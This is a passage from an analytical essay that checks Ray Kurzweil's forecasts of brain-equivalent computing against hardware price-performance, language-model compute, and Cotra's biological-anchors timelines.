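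In mammals the two problems are harder to separate. Researchers cannot record every neuron in a human brain, so they would have to infer most parameters from preserved tissue, using rules learned in smaller animals. Electron microscopes reveal few of the relevant molecules, and expansion microscopy shows only the proteins that researchers have labeled. They must therefore decide which molecules matter before scanning the tissue, and Schons accepts that there could be hundreds.

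## Comparing the figure with computers and AI systems

Kurzweil expected any shortage of brain data to be temporary. In 2005 he forecast that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy enough hardware to match a human brain, and that software reproducing the brain's functions would take about a decade longer. He based the hardware forecast on when computers would reach 10^16 calculations per second, so we can compare it with the machines companies have built since.

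### From a speed to a date

His nearest-term forecast was that supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s. In 2005 IBM was finishing Blue Gene/L, which had a planned speed of 3.6 × 10^14, already above his lowest estimate for the brain. The forecast was right. Japan's K computer reached 1.05 × 10^16 FLOP/s on the November 2011 TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. This test is fairly strict because it counts only work the machine actually completes, using 64-bit numbers.

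Personal computers were much further from the figure. Kurzweil wrote that they performed more than 10^9 calculations per second in 2005, and he projected in a chart that $1,000 would buy 10^16 by 2025. He then suggested two ways to reach the figure sooner. One was to use chips designed for a single kind of repetitive calculation, which could do a thousand times as much work for the same money. He thought this would bring the date forward by about eight years. The other was to use the idle computing power on the internet, at least 99 per cent of the total, which could increase capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He therefore settled on about 2020.

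Idle computers are a poor substitute for a dedicated one when simulating a brain. In 2020 volunteers lent enough of them to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, to pass 10^18 operations per second. Folding@home can split its work into pieces that run separately for hours, but the parts of a brain simulation have to exchange signals constantly, and home internet connections are far too slow for that.

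Kurzweil also forecast that by about 2018, $1,000 would buy 10^13 bits of working memory, his estimate of a person's functional memory. Memory for desktop computers cost very roughly $8 a gigabyte that year, so $1,000 bought about 10^12 bits, a tenth of what he expected.

### What $1,000 buys

The best check on the 2025 date is Kurzweil's own record of price-performance, the number of operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In 2024 he told Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that the latest point on his chart was 135 billion calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar. For $1,000, that makes

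1.35 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second,

which is 74 times less than 10^16.

Kurzweil also gave a higher figure in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book. There he put it at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. With both figures, he described the growth since 1939 as 75-quadrillionfold, from a starting point of 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. Multiplying those two numbers gives about 5 × 10^11, which matches the higher figure. The lower one implies growth of about 19-quadrillionfold. Even the higher figure is only one-twentieth of what his forecast requires.

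The forecast failed because growth was slower than Kurzweil expected. Going from about 10^9 to 10^16 in 20 years requires a doubling every ten months or so. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book came out. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months. If this rate continues from the 2023 figure of 1.35 × 10^14 operations per second, $1,000 will buy 10^16 in about 2031.

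His chart already includes the specialised chips that he thought would bring the date forward, so his later forecast of 2020 missed by more than his original one of 2025. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the book, the chart's last two points are for Google's tensor processing units, chips built for neural networks. Google rents these out rather than selling them, so placing them on a chart of purchase prices takes some guesswork.

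### How precision changes the answer

A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less accurate, but a circuit that multiplies short numbers takes up much less of a chip, so many more fit. Short numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. A speed in operations per second therefore means little unless we know how many bits each number uses.

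Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, shows how much the count depends on the precision of the numbers. It performs about 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. For 4-bit numbers, Nvidia advertises 3.4 × 10^15, half of which comes from skipping some multiplications by zero. Per $1,000, the card provides 5 × 10^13 operations per second by the first measure, about 1/200 of 10^16, and 1.7 × 10^15 by the second, about a sixth of 10^16.

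The right precision depends on the program. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for the strength of a synapse, so a simple model of the brain could probably use fast, low-precision arithmetic. But a simulation that solves differential equations for each neuron's membrane adds up thousands of tiny changes every second, and rounding errors could make its results inaccurate. Insisting on 64 bits for everything would therefore be unfair to Kurzweil, though 4 bits may not be enough for every model of a brain.

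Lower precision also accounts for part of the recent growth in price-performance. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, counting only 32-bit operations. They found that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years, much slower than Kurzweil's 16 months.

Kurzweil's 2024 book also overstates the speed of a Google Cloud A3 virtual machine. He writes that one could carry out about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second in 2023, 2,600 times his figure for the brain. An A3 machine has eight Nvidia H100 chips, and each performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a total of about 8 × 10^15. The larger number matches what Google advertised for thousands of these machines working together. A single machine is still close to 10^16, but its chips alone cost something like $200,000.

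### What an error in the estimate costs

Kurzweil argued that his forecasts did not depend on an accurate estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He wrote that an underestimate by a factor of a thousand would delay his predicted dates by only about eight years, a factor of a million by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21 years.

With steady exponential growth, the delay is easy to calculate:

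delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error).

A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so a delay of eight years means doubling about every ten months. At a steady rate, each further factor of 1,000 would take another eight years. Kurzweil's next two take seven and six years because he assumed that the growth rate would itself increase, with the doubling time shrinking from ten months to about seven.

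| Assumed growth in price-performance | Error of 1,000 | Error of a million | Error of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil in 2005, accelerating | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| Doubling every 400 days, his estimate of the rate in 2005 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Doubling every 16 months, from his 2024 book | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years, from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The acceleration has not happened. By his own numbers, the doubling time was about 13 months in 2005 and has averaged 16 months since. *Will our children become cyborgs?* fits a single exponential to almost the whole chart, starting from its second point, and gets a doubling time of 18.4 months.

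His argument is still partly right, because steady growth turns large errors in the estimate into moderate errors in the date. At 16 months per doubling, each order of magnitude shifts the date by between four and five years, so Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 corresponds to about 18 years. That is short in the history of technology but long compared with the gap between Kurzweil's forecasts for hardware and software.

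Kurzweil's most distant date, 2045 for the singularity, depends even more on acceleration. As AI Impacts reconstructs the argument, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s, and he based the date on the second figure. (Elsewhere in the book he expected $1,000 to match a thousand brains by 2030, which would be 10^19 calculations per second, 100 times his other figure for about the same time.) If price-performance keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy only about 10^19 calculations per second in 2045. He told Science Friday that he was keeping the 2045 date.

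### His later figures for the brain

Kurzweil's estimate for the brain has also changed. Before the 2005 book, he used 2 × 10^16. In *The Singularity*, a talk on Edge's website, he predicted that $1,000 of computing would match "20 million billion calculations per second" in about twenty years. The 2005 book used 10^16. *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that the 2024 book lowers the estimate to 10^14, but this review is the only source for that change here, so the claim needs some caution.

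Kurzweil gave a still lower figure in the Science Friday interview. He said he had calculated that it would take about a trillion calculations per second to do what human beings can do, and that this would happen in 2029. Taken literally, 10^12 is a ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure. It also doesn't fit the 2029 forecast. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, his 1999 book predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach a trillion calculations per second in 2009. An ordinary processor of that year fell well short of this, but a graphics card costing about $400 exceeded it. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, since he was describing a chart that uses that unit. That would be 10^15 for $1,000, which his trend reaches in about 2027.

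The table shows when $1,000 buys each amount of computation, starting from 1.35 × 10^14 in 2023 and assuming that the amount doubles every 16 months both before and after 2023.

| Calculations per second | Who gave the figure | Year for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Kurzweil, 2024 interview, taken literally | About 2014 |
| 10^14 | Kurzweil, 2024 book, according to the review | About 2022 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | About 2027 |
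| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005, for the functions of all brain regions | About 2031 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, 2005, for copying a particular person | About 2045 |

If a brain needs 10^14 operations per second, the revised figure, Kurzweil's date of 2020 was only about two years too early, and his date of 2025 was too late. If it needs 10^12, both dates were much too late. His 2005 forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second was wrong under either figure, because it was about the price of computing and not how much a brain needs.

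A lower figure also makes hardware less important in explaining when AI could reach human level. Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2005. If 10^14 FLOP/s is enough for a brain, the largest laboratories have had fast enough machines for two decades, but lacked the program or the much larger amount of computation needed to make one.

### Running a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a different comparison because we can calculate how much computation they use. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are numbers set during training, and they play roughly the role of synaptic weights. To produce a token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by some value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter.

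Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025, has 41 billion of them, out of 675 billion parameters in total. At 100 tokens per second, it needs

2 × 41 × 10^9 × 100 ≈ 10^13 FLOP/s.

This is about a thousandth of Kurzweil's 10^16. A machine performing 10^16 operations per second would have enough arithmetic capacity to run a thousand copies of the model, each writing about 30 times as fast as a person talks. Working through a hard problem in 10,000 tokens before answering would take the model about 10^15 operations, which such a machine could perform in a tenth of a second.

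The calculation leaves out several costs. A model also compares each new token with the ones before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. Consider a model with 60 layers, each passing on 8,000 numbers per token. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the comparisons take about

4 × 100,000 × 8,000 × 60 ≈ 2 × 10^11 operations per token,

more than twice as many as the parameters do in Mistral's model. Engineers have ways to reduce this, but a long document can still multiply the total.

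As with brain simulations, moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, writing 100 tokens a second for a single user means reading about 4.1 terabytes of parameters every second. An H100 chip can do arithmetic about a hundred times faster than this requires, but it could not keep up because it can read only 3.35 terabytes a second. Companies address this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. The inactive parameters also have to stay in memory, since the next token may require them.

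The comparison's largest omission is the difference in ability between the program and a brain. No one has shown that Mistral's model, which uses 10^13 operations per second, can do everything a brain does. It doesn't control a body, and it doesn't normally change its parameters while it works, whereas a brain changes its synapses. The calculation does show that a program can write fluent text and working software with far fewer than 10^16 operations per second, so Kurzweil's figure looks higher than tasks like these require.

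### Training compared with a lifetime

A person's brain learns while it runs, so a fairer comparison for training is the total over many years. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. At Kurzweil's speed, the brain's lifetime total is therefore

10^16 × 10^9 = 10^25 operations.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

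6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is almost four times the lifetime total, or almost 40 times if a brain needs only Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 lifetimes at Kurzweil's speed.

Language models therefore take little computation to run by the standard of 10^16 operations per second, but a lot to train, partly because they need far more text than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years, and Llama's training text was tens of thousands of times longer. The word count doesn't include what a child takes in by seeing, touching and moving.

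The ratio of 4 or 50 shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much worse machines are at learning. The comparison doesn't count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's inborn structure. It also leaves out some of the computation used to develop AI models, since companies run many experiments before the final training run, and some train their models on text that other models generated. And a trained model works for millions of people at once, whereas each person has to learn to read separately.

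### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used an estimate of the brain's computation in a much more elaborate forecast, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated when people could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her forecast depended mainly on the cost of training a brain-like program, whereas Kurzweil's date for hardware depended on the cost of running one.

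Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raised it to about 10^16 because she assumed that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. She then considered several "anchors", biological quantities that might indicate how much computation training would take. The smallest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP before she adjusted it upwards. The largest, about 10^41 FLOP, was all the computation that the nervous systems of our ancestors and other animals performed over the history of evolution.

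Most of her weight, 65 per cent, went to three anchors between these. They assume a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain, and apply what researchers knew about how much data larger networks need:

training computation = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. This takes about a second for predicting the next word, but might take years for running a company. This term alone can change the total by many orders of magnitude, and Cotra used short, medium and long versions. Finally, she projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend and how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was about 2050.

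Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and future AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. In his view, even the most computation researchers can afford may not be enough until they find the right method, after which a small amount may be enough. He noted that Moravec used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level machines by 2010. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were still useful as a rough upper limit, because people might find a method that needed less computation but were unlikely to need much more than the larger anchors.

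Later results have mostly favoured earlier dates than Cotra's. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 30,000 in ten years, compared with 16 if it halves every two and a half years. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and progress on other abilities may have been slower. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to an earlier date, about 2040.

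Yudkowsky's criticism holds up fairly well for the precise date, because a wrong guess about methods mattered more than any plausible error about the brain. But the anchors were still of some use. Training runs passed the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 in the early 2020s, about when language models became good enough for ordinary work. Training runs are still far below the middle anchors, so if AI becomes transformative soon, Cotra will have given too little weight to the smallest anchor. This timing may also be a coincidence, because companies were increasing computation quickly and would have passed 10^24 around then anyway.

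### What AI systems do without a simulated brain

None of these language models simulates a brain. Their units compute a weighted sum of inputs, an idea taken from neuroscience, but their designers didn't copy the connections from a map of a brain's wiring or reverse-engineer a brain region. Engineers chose the general structure, and training set the strengths of the connections.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil largely accepts this change of approach. He describes neural networks as an old idea that became practical only once hardware was cheap, and reports that price-performance improved about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. He recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and vision at MIT, thought machines were at least two decades from being able to describe the content of an image. Google presented such a system the following month, and its engineers did not have to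 work out what each part of the visual cortex does before building it.

The abilities of AI systems have broadened a great deal since then. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI systems can also complete some programming jobs that take a professional several hours. No existing brain simulation can hold a conversation or write code, and the best-tested one predicts feeding and grooming reflexes in a fruit fly.

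Whether AI systems have human-level intelligence depends on the test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if people questioning it by text could not tell it from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36 per cent of the time without those instructions.

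That result falls short of the standard in Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil calls their rules much harder than other versions of the test. Three judges each interview every candidate for two hours, which gives them far more time to catch a program losing track of the conversation or contradicting itself. Kurzweil also points out that in any version of the test, a program has to hide some of its abilities, because instantly solving every mathematical problem would reveal that it is a machine.

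He has set a still higher standard for 2029. *New Book*, a reposted review, quotes the 2024 book as promising AI that is "better than all humans" in "every skill possessed by any human". A machine could do most office work as well as people and still fall short of this standard, particularly if the skills include nursing a patient or repairing a roof. People who disagree about whether AI has reached human level often use different standards and also disagree about what the systems can do.

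According to *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024), Kurzweil thought AI was held back in 2024 because it lost track of earlier parts of long inputs, lacked a robust model of how the real world works, and missed social signals such as tone of voice. The first problem has eased, since some models can now take in a million tokens at once, and newer ones can process speech directly. Progress on common sense about the real world is harder to judge. A model may answer an expert's question correctly and then make a mistake that a child would notice, so a high average score does not guarantee that it will do a whole job reliably. In a March 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), Kurzweil repeated his date of 2029 and said that software improvements were adding to those in hardware.

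Brain simulation is no longer the obvious way to get the software. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast depended on brain research to supply the programs by about 2030. If his date for human-level AI is right, it will probably be because companies trained networks on huge amounts of text and other data. He would then have been right that cheap computing matters, but mostly wrong about where the programs would come from.

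Brain simulation is still useful for purposes that language models cannot serve, such as showing how a drug will affect a particular circuit or reproducing the memories in someone's synapses. Brain research could also help AI designers understand how a child learns to talk from so few words. Trained networks might in turn speed up the simulations, as they already do by tracing neurons through microscope images.
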